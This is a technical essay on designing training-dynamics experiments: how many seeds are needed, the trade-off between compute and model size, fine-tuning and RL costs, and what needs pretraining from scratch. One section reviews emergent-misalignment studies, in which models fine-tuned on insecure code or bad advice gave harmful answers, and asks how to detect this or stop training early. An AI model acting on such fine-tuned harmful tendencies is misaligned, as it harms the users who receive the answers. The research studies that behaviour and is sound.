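One run is enough to prove that an outcome is possible. Finding a rare outcome, or showing that it is rare, can take many. If it occurs in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

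1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| True rate | Seeds for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Training Pythia-410M with 29 seeds would take about 73,700 A100-hours, slightly more than a single run of a 12-billion-parameter model. Ten seeds would have a 35% chance of missing an outcome that occurs in one run in ten.

The true failure rate is also hard to estimate from a few failures. The two outliers among ten 410-million-parameter runs are compatible with a rate from 2.5% to 56%. No failures in ten runs, as at each of the smaller sizes, is compatible with a rate of up to 26%. If all five sizes had the same failure rate, two failures would both occur at the largest size about 4% of the time (all calculated). PolyPythias therefore provides some evidence that the 410-million-parameter model is less stable, but not enough to estimate how much less.

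Using only a few seeds is a serious limitation for safety research. If a harmful tendency developed in only one training run in 100, a study with ten seeds would have about a 10% chance of including such a run.

### Mechanisms that every run develops

One clear counterexample disproves a claim that every model of a certain kind develops a mechanism, but no number of successes can prove it. If all ten runs develop the mechanism, we can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 74%. At the same confidence level, three successes in three runs give a lower bound of only 37%, and reaching a bound of 95% would take 59 successes without a failure.

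Researchers also have to decide what counts as the same mechanism. Attention heads that help tell word senses apart can sit in different layers in different seeds, as described in the first section. *Start Making Sense(s)* therefore treats whether these heads appear at similar times and in similar places as a separate question. A claim about what the heads do may hold for every seed even if their locations vary.

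The timing of a change can also vary between seeds. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, subliminal learning through number lists was weak at early checkpoints and then increased sharply, but at different steps in different 160-million-parameter models. Averaging ten such curves would show a gradual rise that no single run had, so researchers should plot each seed separately and report the range of steps at which the increase occurred.

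Running more seeds of the same training procedure, as PolyPythias does with ten, can't show that a mechanism also develops with other data or architectures. For a claim about language models in general, a few seeds of each of several architectures, as in Parc, can be more informative than many seeds of one architecture.

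## When is one larger model worth more than many small ones?

The compute for extra seeds could be used to train a larger model instead. More seeds give a better estimate of how a result varies at one model size, but can't show whether it holds at another. The choice depends on how much compute the larger model needs and on whether small models show the behaviour at all.

### The exchange rate

Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model took 72,300 A100-hours to train. The table shows how many models of each smaller size could be fully trained in the same number of A100-hours, calculated from the GPU-hours that Biderman and colleagues report. In the last column, each model trains on 25 tokens per parameter, as the largest one did, instead of the full 300 billion tokens.

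| Model | Runs with 300 billion tokens each | Runs with 25 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 142 | 24,000 |
| 160M | 70 | 5,300 |
| 410M | 28 | 830 |
| 1.0B | 15 | 180 |
| 2.8B | 5 | 22 |
| 6.9B | 2.2 | 3.8 |

By the 6ND rule, compute rises in proportion to model size N if the number of tokens D stays fixed. If D grows with the model, so that D = kN, the compute is 6kN², and doubling the size quadruples it. The 12-billion-parameter model is about 29 times as large as the 410-million one, so it takes roughly 29 times the compute if both train on the same number of tokens, and about 860 times if the tokens grow with size.

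At 410 million parameters, 28 runs are about enough to see the one-in-ten outcomes discussed earlier. With 142 runs at 70 million parameters, researchers would have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs in about one run in 48. Extra seeds improve estimates of averages less as their number grows. Ten public seeds already exist at each of these sizes, so adding 28 more at 410 million parameters would only halve the standard error of an average.

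### Patterns that hold across sizes

The broadest evidence that small models can stand in for large ones comes from Michaelov and colleagues. They covered Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, two sizes of GPT-2 and the three architectures in Parc, trained on two different text collections. At each checkpoint, they fitted a regression to the probabilities the model gave to about 78,000 words in context:

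log P(word) ≈ a · log frequency + b · log 5-gram probability + c · similarity

The 5-gram probability is how often the word follows the four words before it, and the similarity is how close the word's meaning is to that of its context. Every model went through three phases. At first, a and c rose while b stayed near zero or fell slightly below it. Then a fell and b rose. Finally, all three levelled off. When the effect of word frequency peaked, the three predictors explained between 86% and 98% of the variance, depending on the model. After the first 128 steps, they explained at least half of the variance at every checkpoint of every model.

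The phases differed in degree and timing across model sizes. Larger models moved further away from word frequency and relied more on longer sequences, and the regression explained their final predictions less well. In Pythia, larger models generally reached each phase earlier, but the larger of the two GPT-2 sizes reached them later. A study of the 14-million-parameter model alone would therefore have found the right sequence of phases, but not when a larger model would go through them or how far it would go. Neither of the two non-transformer architectures had a model above 169 million parameters, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of scale.

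Tigges and colleagues also found that circuits emerge at similar points in training across model sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude from their probes that trends in smaller models reliably predict those in larger ones, though their largest model has only 410 million parameters.

*DataDecide* (2025) tested a more practical kind of transfer, with models of up to 1 billion parameters trained on 25 different corpora with three seeds. For about 80% of pairs of corpora, the ranking at one small size, such as 150 million parameters, correctly predicted which would give the better 1-billion-parameter model. If tokens grow in proportion to size, a 150-million-parameter run takes about 2% of the larger run's compute (calculated), so small runs are a very efficient way to choose data. But 25 corpora form 300 pairs, and the small models would get about 60 of them wrong. A claim about one particular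 pair would still need to be checked at the larger size.

### Effects that small models miss

Some effects barely exist in small models. One example is the link between how often a number appears in the training data and how well the model does arithmetic with it. Biderman and colleagues asked models to multiply a number from 0 to 99 by a number from 1 to 50. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the most and least frequent tenths of the first numbers when the prompt contained four worked examples.

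| Step | 160M | 1.0B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The gap never exceeded 13 points in the two smaller models but grew to 66 and 76 points in the two larger ones. Training 28 seeds of the 410-million-parameter model would probably not have revealed this growth, however precise the measurements.

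The paper dates the change to after step 65,000, but the gap in the 2.8-billion-parameter model was already 33.6 points at step 39,000. The result also depends on the prompt. Without worked examples, the same model's gap at the end of training was only 4.0 points, compared with 15.2 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 42.2 for the largest model.

The small models also rarely got the answers right, even with 16 examples. If a model fails on nearly every question, its accuracy can't differ much between frequent and rare numbers. The absence of a gap therefore doesn't show that small models learn from frequency differently than large ones do. Testing them on an easier task, or measuring the probability they give to the right answer, might reveal a similar pattern.

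Small models can also show effects that larger ones don't. In the smallest Pythia models, performance declines late in training, which researchers call saturation. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, compared the best and final checkpoints of Pythia-160M:

| Test | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA accuracy | 40.3% | 38.0% |
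| StoryCloze accuracy | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| SciQ accuracy | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| ARC-Easy accuracy | 46.5% | 43.2% |
| WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | 30.5 | 33.4 |

Van der Wal and colleagues found that benchmark performance dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 across the seeds of every model size except 410 million parameters, so the drop isn't the result of one unlucky run. At 410 million parameters, Godey and colleagues still saw the loss on the training corpus rise late in the run, so the size at which the decline disappears depends on the measure.

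They attribute the decline to the output head. Its input is a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's width, so the matrix of token scores across all contexts can't have a rank above d. To test how much rank a model needs, they froze several larger models and trained new output heads of limited rank on their internal representations. Predictions became noticeably worse once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of the model's size. Pythia-160M's width of 768 is below that level, while Pythia-410M's is 1,024. In the smaller models, the output head's weights also changed abruptly at about the time performance fell.

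The cause is still in dispute. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) argues that the output head also harms training, because more than 95% of the gradient's magnitude is lost on the way back to the earlier layers. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026) tested this with five pairs of seeds on small models and found no proof that losing this gradient does harm. The part of the gradient that doesn't reach the earlier layers still trains the output head.

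Pythia's design probably contributes to the problem. If the 160-million-parameter model had been trained on 25 tokens per parameter, it would have stopped around step 1,900 (calculated), long before the decline. Late training also differs by size in other ways. *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) reports that many layers of the larger Pythia models settle early, while those of the smaller models settle only towards the end. For research on late training, ten seeds of Pythia-410M are therefore likely to be more useful than 25 of Pythia-160M, which would take about the same compute.

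### When chance looks like a threshold

The term-frequency result comes from one run per size, as do most claims that an ability appears at a certain scale. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that an apparent threshold in such studies can be due to chance. On some tasks, scores across seeds are bimodal, meaning that some runs learn the task, others don't, and few fall in between. The share of runs that learn the task may rise gradually with model size, but a single run at each size can't show this because it either succeeds or fails.

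Suppose a successful run scores 85% and a failed one 5%, and the chance of success rises steadily over five sizes (the numbers are invented):

| Size | Chance of success | Average score over many seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 10% | 13% |
| 2 | 30% | 29% |
| 3 | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | 70% | 61% |
| 5 (largest) | 90% | 77% |

A team that trains one model per size has a 57% chance of seeing a perfect threshold, where every model below some size fails and every model from that size up succeeds, even though nothing special happens at any size. The threshold could appear at any of the four steps between sizes, and two teams that each found one would agree on its position only 29% of the time. Training ten seeds at the middle size would almost certainly expose the mistake, since the chance that all ten succeed or all ten fail is 0.2%. With three seeds, the chance that all have the same outcome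 is 25%.

Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in very small models trained to add long numbers. They trained on sums of up to 35 digits and tested on 40, with 200 seeds per size. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average and the share of successful runs changed more gradually. Scaling curves were smooth for some seeds and abrupt for others. No run succeeded below a certain minimum size, but this was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Each run took up to six hours on one A100. These experiments and a similar counting task with 250 seeds per size would together have taken at most about 23,000 A100-hours (calculated), less than a third of one Pythia-12B run.

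Full pretraining runs would have cost far too much, so for larger models the team replaced the last attention layer and output head of Qwen2.5 models with random weights and continued training. When multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, made up 10% of the new training data, the 80 versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at least 25%, the score from guessing. All versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or higher. The split remained when the team measured loss instead of accuracy, so strict scoring alone didn't cause it. The overall training loss showed no such split, so runs with similar overall loss can differ in what they have learned.

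It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary pretraining. All the Qwen versions started with the same weights in nearly every layer, and the group near zero had failed to learn the answer format, which isn't the same as lacking the knowledge. PolyPythias offers some evidence against a widespread problem, since models of the same size trained with different seeds had similar benchmark accuracy, apart from the two failed runs. But it covers only smaller models and standard benchmarks.

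Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the term-frequency effect. If the three largest of Pythia's eight sizes show the effect and the other five don't, as the paper's summary suggests, an effect unrelated to size would produce that exact split one time in 56 (calculated). The size at which the effect first appears is much less certain. Biderman and colleagues used the models trained on deduplicated data, so researchers could repeat the test on the other eight models without any new training. The data would differ slightly, but if the effect first appeared at a different size, that would be a clear warning against relying on the original boundary.

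### Combining small and large runs

A mixed design uses many seeds at small sizes to measure the trend and the variation, then two or three seeds at the largest size the available compute allows to test whether the trend continues. The table gives the calculated compute for one version, with and without the runs that are already public.

| Model | Runs | A100-hours from scratch | A100-hours using public runs |
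|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 10 | 5,100 | 0 |
| 160M | 10 | 10,300 | 0 |
| 410M | 10 | 25,400 | 0 |
| 2.8B | 3 | 42,720 | 28,480 |
| Total | 33 | 83,520 | 28,480 |

With the public runs, the study needs only two new models, which would cost about $84,000 at the price derived earlier. Repeating the original 2.8-billion-parameter run to check for hardware and software effects would add 14,240 hours.

Before looking at any results from the larger models, the researchers should write down the prediction, the measure, the checkpoint and the exact prompt. The prompt matters because the 2.8-billion-parameter model would pass or fail on the term-frequency gap depending on whether the prompt included worked examples.

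For a score that changes steadily with size, they can fit a straight line to the small runs and calculate a 95% range for the average of the large ones:

prediction ± t · s · √(1/m + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

x is the logarithm of model size, with x₀ for the large model, xᵢ for each small run and x̄ for the average over the small runs. There are n small runs and m large ones, s is the spread of the small runs around the line, and t is about 2.05 for 30 runs. In the design above, the range is the prediction plus or minus 1.9s. If the line predicts 85% accuracy and s is two points, an average below 81.2% or above 88.8% across the large runs would refute the transfer. The biggest term under the square root comes from the gap in size between the small models and the large one, so a third or fourth large run narrows the range only a little.

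The formula assumes that results vary equally between runs at every model size, which may be wrong. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions. On sentences that require knowledge of grammatical structure, three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored zero. An average would hide such a split, so researchers should report every large run separately.

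Predictions about whether a mechanism develops at all need a different rule. If all 30 small runs develop it, we can be 95% confident that the rate at those sizes is at least 90%, assuming it is the same at all three sizes. At a rate of 90%, three large runs would include at least one failure 27% of the time, but two or more only 3% of the time. Two failures would therefore refute the claim that the mechanism is as common in the larger model, while one would refute only the stronger claim that every model develops it.

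Even if the prediction holds, it supports transfer only up to 2.8 billion parameters. Measuring the public 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models would extend the test without further training, but with one run each they can reveal only large departures from the trend. If the prediction fails, the next step that needs the least compute is to add seeds at 1 billion parameters, which take 4,830 A100-hours each. These would show whether the pattern changes gradually or breaks down between the two sizes.

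## Are fine-tuning and reinforcement learning runs a cheaper way to study training?

Researchers can repeat a fine-tuning run dozens of times, even on a large model, because each run starts from weights that someone else has already pretrained. A short run takes minutes or hours on one chip. Reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers, usually takes far more compute than fine-tuning. Both can show how a trained model changes with further training, but they reveal much less about how pretraining produced it.

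### What a fine-tuning run costs

Researchers often freeze the original weights and train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead. For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, the model then uses

W + s · BA

where B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and s is a constant. The number r is the adapter's rank. Training changes only A and B, which hold r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. The backward pass can skip the gradients of the frozen weights, so training takes about 4ND FLOP instead of 6ND.

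The table compares fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens with the first training stage of OLMo 2 7B. The fine-tuning figures are calculated at the same chip speed.

| Training | Tokens | FLOP | H100 time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, first stage | 3.9 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ | 108,000 hours |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | 17 minutes |
| Fine-tuning an adapter | 10 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 11 minutes |

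Real runs are slower because short texts and small batches use the chip less efficiently. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that training a rank-32 adapter on one H100- or H200-class chip takes 20 to 75 minutes, depending on the model. At 75 minutes per run, the 29 seeds needed for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-ten outcome at least once would take only 36 GPU-hours.

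Adapters also make it practical to save every step. A rank-32 adapter on all the attention and feedforward matrices of OLMo 2 7B has about 80 million parameters (calculated from its 32 layers, width of 4,096 and feedforward width of 11,008). If the 10 million tokens take 500 steps, the checkpoints need this much storage:

| Saved | Adapter | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at one step | 0.16 GB | 14 GB |
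| Weights at all 500 steps | 80 GB | 7 TB |
| Weights and optimizer state at all 500 steps | 560 GB | 49 TB |

The adapter also needs one copy of the original model, another 14 GB.

Because the adapter run takes so little compute, measurement takes most of the total. Running one million test tokens through the model takes a twentieth of the compute of the adapter run, so doing it at all 500 steps takes 25 times as much compute as the training. Studies of behaviour often need generated answers and a second model to judge them, which takes more compute still.

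### Why reinforcement learning costs more

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which measures the energy used to develop Olmo 3, divides RL into a generator that writes answers and a trainer that updates the weights. Generation took most of the time and energy. Generating a token takes fewer FLOP than training on it (2N versus 6N), but the chip has to read all the weights again for each new token. A 7-billion-parameter model has 14 GB of weights, which take about 4 milliseconds to read at an H100's peak memory speed, so a 10,000-token answer takes at least 42 seconds (calculated). Answers generated at the same time can share each read of the weights, but the longest ones can still delay the rest.

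The compute needed per step can also change during a run. Ettinger and colleagues report that answers from their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model became longer during RL before levelling off. They also tried to save time by excluding overlong wrong answers from training, but the model then wrote longer answers on average, and generating the extra text took more time than the exclusion saved.

An RL budget based on training speed alone will be too low. The measurements in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* exclude generating answers, checking them, coordinating the processes, and repeatedly copying the updated weights to the generator. The extended RL run for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took slightly more H100-hours than the first stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 7B. Smaller experiments are possible, and Ettinger and colleagues recommend their RL-Zero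 setup, which starts from a base model, because it reached reasonable performance faster and with much less compute than DAPO, a common benchmark for this kind of training.

RL has an additional source of variation. Two fine-tuning runs can use the same batches in the same order, but in RL each model generates its own training text. A small difference in the weights can change an answer, which changes the next update and then later answers. This makes it harder to compare a changed run with a control, so researchers will probably need more repeats. They should also save the answers and rewards, or they won't know what the model trained on, and a billion tokens take up only about 4 GB.

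Changing the starting model may require new data too. Ai2 used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on AMD MI250X chips to generate data for Olmo 3's post-training and to filter the RL prompts. The filter removed prompts the model already solved too often to learn from, so a different model may need a different set of prompts.

### Does misalignment appear suddenly?

The best-known experiments on fine-tuning trajectories concern emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on code with hidden security flaws, and some models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course.

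Turner and colleagues then reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using datasets of bad medical, financial and sports advice. With a rank-1 adapter, they found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour and a sudden change in the adapter's direction. If such a change reliably came with misalignment, developers could watch for it during training.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested this on the same model with adapters of rank 1 and rank 32. They trained on risky financial advice for about 700 steps, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. Another set of runs used the reverse order. They saved the adapter every five steps and measured how its path turned:

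cos(v₍ₜ₊₅₎ − vₜ, v₍ₜ₋₅₎ − vₜ)

Here vₜ is the adapter's weight vector at step t. A value of −1 means the adapter is moving in a straight line, and +1 means it has reversed. Random movement would give about 0 (calculated), so a rise from −1 may simply mean that the updates have become noisier.

The rank-1 adapter showed a spike near step 200 of the first phase but not in the later phases, and the spike didn't coincide with the rise in misalignment. The paper appears to compare this spike with misalignment scores from the rank-32 adapter, which weakens the finding that the two didn't coincide. It is still a problem for anyone hoping to use the spike as a warning sign that it didn't recur in later phases.

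Rao and colleagues also nearly reached a wrong conclusion about recovery because their safe answers were much longer than their risky ones. After only 40 safe examples, misalignment dropped sharply, and later training on risky advice did not seem to bring it back. Once the team matched the answer lengths, the model became misaligned again.

The adapter can itself make a steady change look sudden. Suppose that W, A and B are single numbers and the data push the weight in one direction with constant strength g. Plain gradient descent on the weight itself changes it by gt after time t. An adapter usually starts with B at zero and A at some value a₀, and its product after the same time is

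(a₀²/2) · sinh(2gt)

which starts slowly and then grows exponentially (calculated). With Adam, the growth is roughly quadratic instead. Anyone who finds an abrupt change should therefore repeat the run with all weights trainable, at least once.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, covered far more models. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, using rank-32 adapters and two seeds, and trained matching models on secure code. Each run had about 40 steps and roughly eight checkpoints. They counted a model as misaligned if it scored significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart on 240 prompts. The table shows the last checkpoint before each model met this criterion and how much of the coding task it had learned by then.

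| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | Step 8, 93% learned | Step 8, 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | Step 24, 97% | Step 12, 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671B) | Not misaligned | Step 36, 99% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Not misaligned | Step 28, 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Not misaligned | Step 32, 100% |

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment from insecure code usually appears after the model has learned the task, so stopping early can prevent it. In one DeepSeek run, the alignment gap between the insecure and secure models stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew quickly. But a gradual decline in alignment would also take time to become statistically significant, so the measured delay depends on how many answers the researchers collect. Three of the five models were misaligned with only one of the two seeds, which is a strong argument for using more seeds.

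The timing also depends on the data. When the team trained on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning 39% of the task. Stopping early enough to prevent this would have meant giving up more than a tenth of the task performance. The misalignment isn't surprising, since many of the test prompts concern harm and safety.

Comparing runs by training loss may be more useful than comparing them by step. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment usually rose as the loss on the fine-tuning data fell. The team tried several learning-rate schedules on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, looking for a run that learned the data equally well but stayed better aligned. Such runs seemed to exist in small tests, but the largest difference shrank steadily as the team used more test questions.

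The usual way of scoring answers can exaggerate sudden changes as well. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100, and answers below 30 count as misaligned if they are coherent. A small shift across that line can look like a jump. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found that his judge used only about ten different scores, and measured a log-probability margin instead:

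M = average log p(misaligned answer) − average log p(aligned answer)

Both answers to each question are fixed in advance. The margin changes continuously and measuring it takes only forward passes, so researchers can measure it at every step. They can then generate answers at just a few checkpoints to confirm that the margin reflects what the model writes.

### Retraining reward models on reweighted data

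Fine-tuning also takes little enough compute that researchers can test predictions about data by retraining. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) did this with reward models, which score answers and supply the reward in some kinds of RL. These models learn from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and often come to favour long or heavily formatted answers regardless of content.

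The team used RM-Bench, a test with three levels. At the Easy level, the correct answer is longer or more formatted than the wrong one. At the Normal level, both answers have the same style, and at the Hard level, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A model that relies on style does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

After training a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, Wang and colleagues estimated susceptibilities, which predict how the loss on each part of the test would respond if one training pair counted slightly more. They collected these in a matrix χ, with a row for each part and a column for each of 74,508 training pairs. They then calculated a new weight for every pair j:

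weight of j = 1 + α(χ⁺t)ⱼ

The vector t = (2, −1, −2) specifies the desired changes in loss on Easy, Normal and Hard. χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ, which gives the smallest reweighting predicted to produce those changes, and α sets its strength. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, so the team swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs. They then trained new reward models on the reweighted data and reused the pair weights for three other models. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five seeds.

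| Model | Easy, before and after | Normal, before and after | Hard, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.6, 73.6 | 70.6, 69.1 | 42.4, 56.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.8, 68.1 | 67.2, 65.9 | 41.5, 57.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 87.7, 71.7 | 71.2, 69.9 | 44.3, 57.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2, 84.2 | 71.5, 71.2 | 46.6, 49.4 |

The reweighting made the Gemma models much less dependent on style, but it didn't make them better judges overall, because the gains on Hard roughly match the losses on Easy. The effect on Llama is small enough to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to test the result, and that the linear theory can't guarantee the size of changes this large.

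Retraining also helped the team explain a side effect. In the Easy part, accuracy on harmless questions that sound dangerous fell by 44.1 points. The team suspected this was because the method had sharply reduced the weights of 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred answer was at least twice as long. When they restored these weights to 1 and retrained with five seeds, the drop shrank to 13.3 points. Testing an explanation like this in pretraining would have required five complete runs.

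Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia B200 chips. The method evaluated all the training pairs at 400 sampled sets of model parameters, and those forward passes alone take as much compute as 133 one-pass training runs (calculated). If the chips worked equally efficiently throughout, one retraining run took roughly 15 B200-hours (also calculated). Retraining therefore takes the smaller share of the compute, and reusing the weights for models of other sizes saves most of the total.

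### Public post-training checkpoints and midtraining

Researchers can study some post-training stages without running them. Ai2 released its OLMo 2 Instruct models after each of three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training (DPO, which trains directly on pairs of answers), and RL. Olmo 3 offers a more elaborate set of paths:

| Olmo 3 variant | Training after the base model |
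|---|---|
| Think | Fine-tuning on reasoning, DPO, RL |
| Instruct | Fine-tuning on reasoning, fine-tuning on instructions, DPO, RL |
| RL-Zero | RL only |

Think and Instruct share their first stage of fine-tuning, so comparing them removes any earlier differences. But they differ in several later stages, so a difference between the finished models can't be attributed to any one of them. Stage-by-stage comparisons also need several model sizes. In *How2Everything*, post-training raised the score of OLMo 2 7B but slightly lowered that of the 1-billion-parameter model, from 6.39 to 5.96.

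Midtraining is harder to study with little compute because its effects depend on when it begins. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) trained Pythia-style models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens. Some models trained only on general web text, while others switched at a certain step to a mixture that included code, mathematics, instructions, question-answer data or higher-quality web text. The paper then fine-tuned every model on four small datasets, with five seeds each.

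In the 1-billion-parameter model, adding code during midtraining reduced the loss after fine-tuning on Python from 2.174 to 1.888, and adding mathematics reduced the loss after fine-tuning on maths problems from 0.942 to 0.851. Mixtures that didn't match the fine-tuning data made almost no difference.

Liu and colleagues also tried switching entirely to code late in the run. In the smaller models used for this test, a 20% share of code from 12.6 billion tokens onward worked better than a 100% share from 83 billion, with only about half as much code (23 billion tokens compared with 45 billion, calculated). In further experiments, a high share of code worked well if it started early, but late additions required a lower share. They suggest that models become less able to adapt as pretraining continues.

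At Pythia-1B's speed, six complete 1-billion-parameter runs of this length would take about 12,400 A100-hours. Branching the five mixtures from one shared run would reduce this to about 7,400 (both figures are calculated). The five seeds per dataset apply only to the fine-tuning.

### Does fine-tuning create mechanisms or reuse them?

If fine-tuning mostly strengthens mechanisms that already exist, its trajectories can't show how those mechanisms formed. Nadaf's experiments are the most direct evidence that fine-tuning reuses existing mechanisms. Before any fine-tuning, he gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same text after describing the speaker as either reckless or careful, and compared the activations. The main directions of difference were similar across four unrelated subjects, with an overlap of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

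He then fine-tuned the model while removing these directions from its activations at every step. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero across three seeds, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning can use structure already present in the original model.

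The removal experiment is less conclusive than it looks because it also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. The behaviour may have failed to spread to other subjects because the model never learned it. All the results come from one model that had already gone through post-training, so Nadaf can't say whether pretraining created the directions.

Zhang and colleagues provide broader but weaker support. They used a model's activations on each question before fine-tuning to predict alignment scores afterwards, and their predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. The rest must come from the fine-tuning data, noise, or features of the model that their method missed.

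Fine-tuning can add new content, though, such as the invented facts in the experiments by Yu and colleagues. Storing a new fact may still rely on an existing mechanism for recalling facts, so this doesn't prove that fine-tuning builds new mechanisms. Nadaf's attempts to edit the finished weights are more suggestive. In one, he cleared the directions from the weights, and further fine-tuning brought back the misalignment and rebuilt about 97% of the relevant structure in the cleared space. Fine-tuning can therefore restore at least some structure missing from the weights, although the rest of the model may have shaped what was rebuilt.

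For short fine-tuning runs that change a model's general behaviour, it seems better to assume by default that the model is reusing what it already knows. This is less certain for long RL runs. One way to investigate them is to run RL from many points in pretraining, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) does with 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on grade-school maths problems. The study uses random rewards, so any improvement must come from something other than learning which answers are correct, such as making better use of what the checkpoint already knows. The learning rate complicates comparisons between checkpoints, since EvoLM's results suggest that a checkpoint can respond worse to further training simply because its learning rate hasn't yet fallen.

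### What these runs can't show about pretraining

Post-training starts too late to show how basic mechanisms form from random weights. A pretrained model already has induction heads, for example, so fine-tuning can show only whether they change. The order in which abilities appear during fine-tuning is also an unreliable guide to pretraining. In two experiments that used the same training method, misalignment appeared after the model learned the task when the data was insecure code, but much earlier when it was medical advice.

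Fine-tuning on a dataset also can't show what the same data would have done during pretraining. Fine-tuning uses fewer tokens, usually a lower learning rate, and often an adapter that limits how the weights can change. The midtraining results suggest that it also matters when the model sees the data.

Repeated fine-tuning runs also can't replace separately pretrained models. The studies by Turner et al., Rao et al. and Nadaf et al. all used the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Researchers can reduce this problem by using PolyPythias, which includes ten 410-million-parameter models pretrained with different seeds. At the original training speed, fine-tuning all ten on 10 million tokens would take less than one A100-hour in total. This would show whether a change from fine-tuning depends on the pretraining seed, if models this small show the behaviour at all.

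## Which questions still require training models from scratch?

Branching from a checkpoint can change only the training that follows it, and fine-tuning starts even later. To study a change that applies from the first step, researchers have to train a new model from scratch, unless someone has already released suitable runs.

### What a released run holds fixed

The table lists six choices that a training run makes at or near its start.

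| What differs from the start | Why one released run can't answer the question | Study that trained new models |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | All its checkpoints come from the same random draw | PolyPythias |
| Early data | Later checkpoints have already learned from the original text | Chen and colleagues |
| Data mixture | A branch can change only the remaining text | *DataDecide* |
| Architecture | The saved weights usually don't fit a different structure | Parc |
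| Optimizer | A branch can switch optimizers, but it inherits weights that the first one produced | *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* |
| Schedule | A branch can change the later learning rate, but not the warmup (the rise at the start) | He and colleagues |

A model trained from scratch doesn't have to be trained to the end if the effect being studied appears early. Training Pythia-1B up to step 2,000 takes about 68 A100-hours, or 1.4% of the full run (calculated). Questions require the most compute when the change has to be made at the start of training and its effect appears only at the end.

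### Testing a cause in small models

Small training runs can test a possible cause, as He and colleagues did with four 31-million-parameter models. In the Pythia models they examined, the warmup ends at step 1,430, during the early reorganization of the output head. These models all have the same warmup, so comparing their checkpoints can't show whether the end of the warmup causes the reorganization. Another possible cause is how fast the output head learns.

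To separate the two, the team started all four small models from the same weights and trained them on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, in the original order. The third column shows the median step at which the features of the output head were strongest. The last column shows when the model's own predictions became as good as those of a probe of its activations.

| Learning rate of the output head | Warmup | Features peaked at step | Predictions caught up by step |
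|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of normal | 1,430 steps | 128 | 2,048 |
| Normal | 1,430 steps | 64 | 1,024 |
| Normal | 715 steps | 64 | 1,024 |
| Four times normal | 1,430 steps | 32 | 1,024 |

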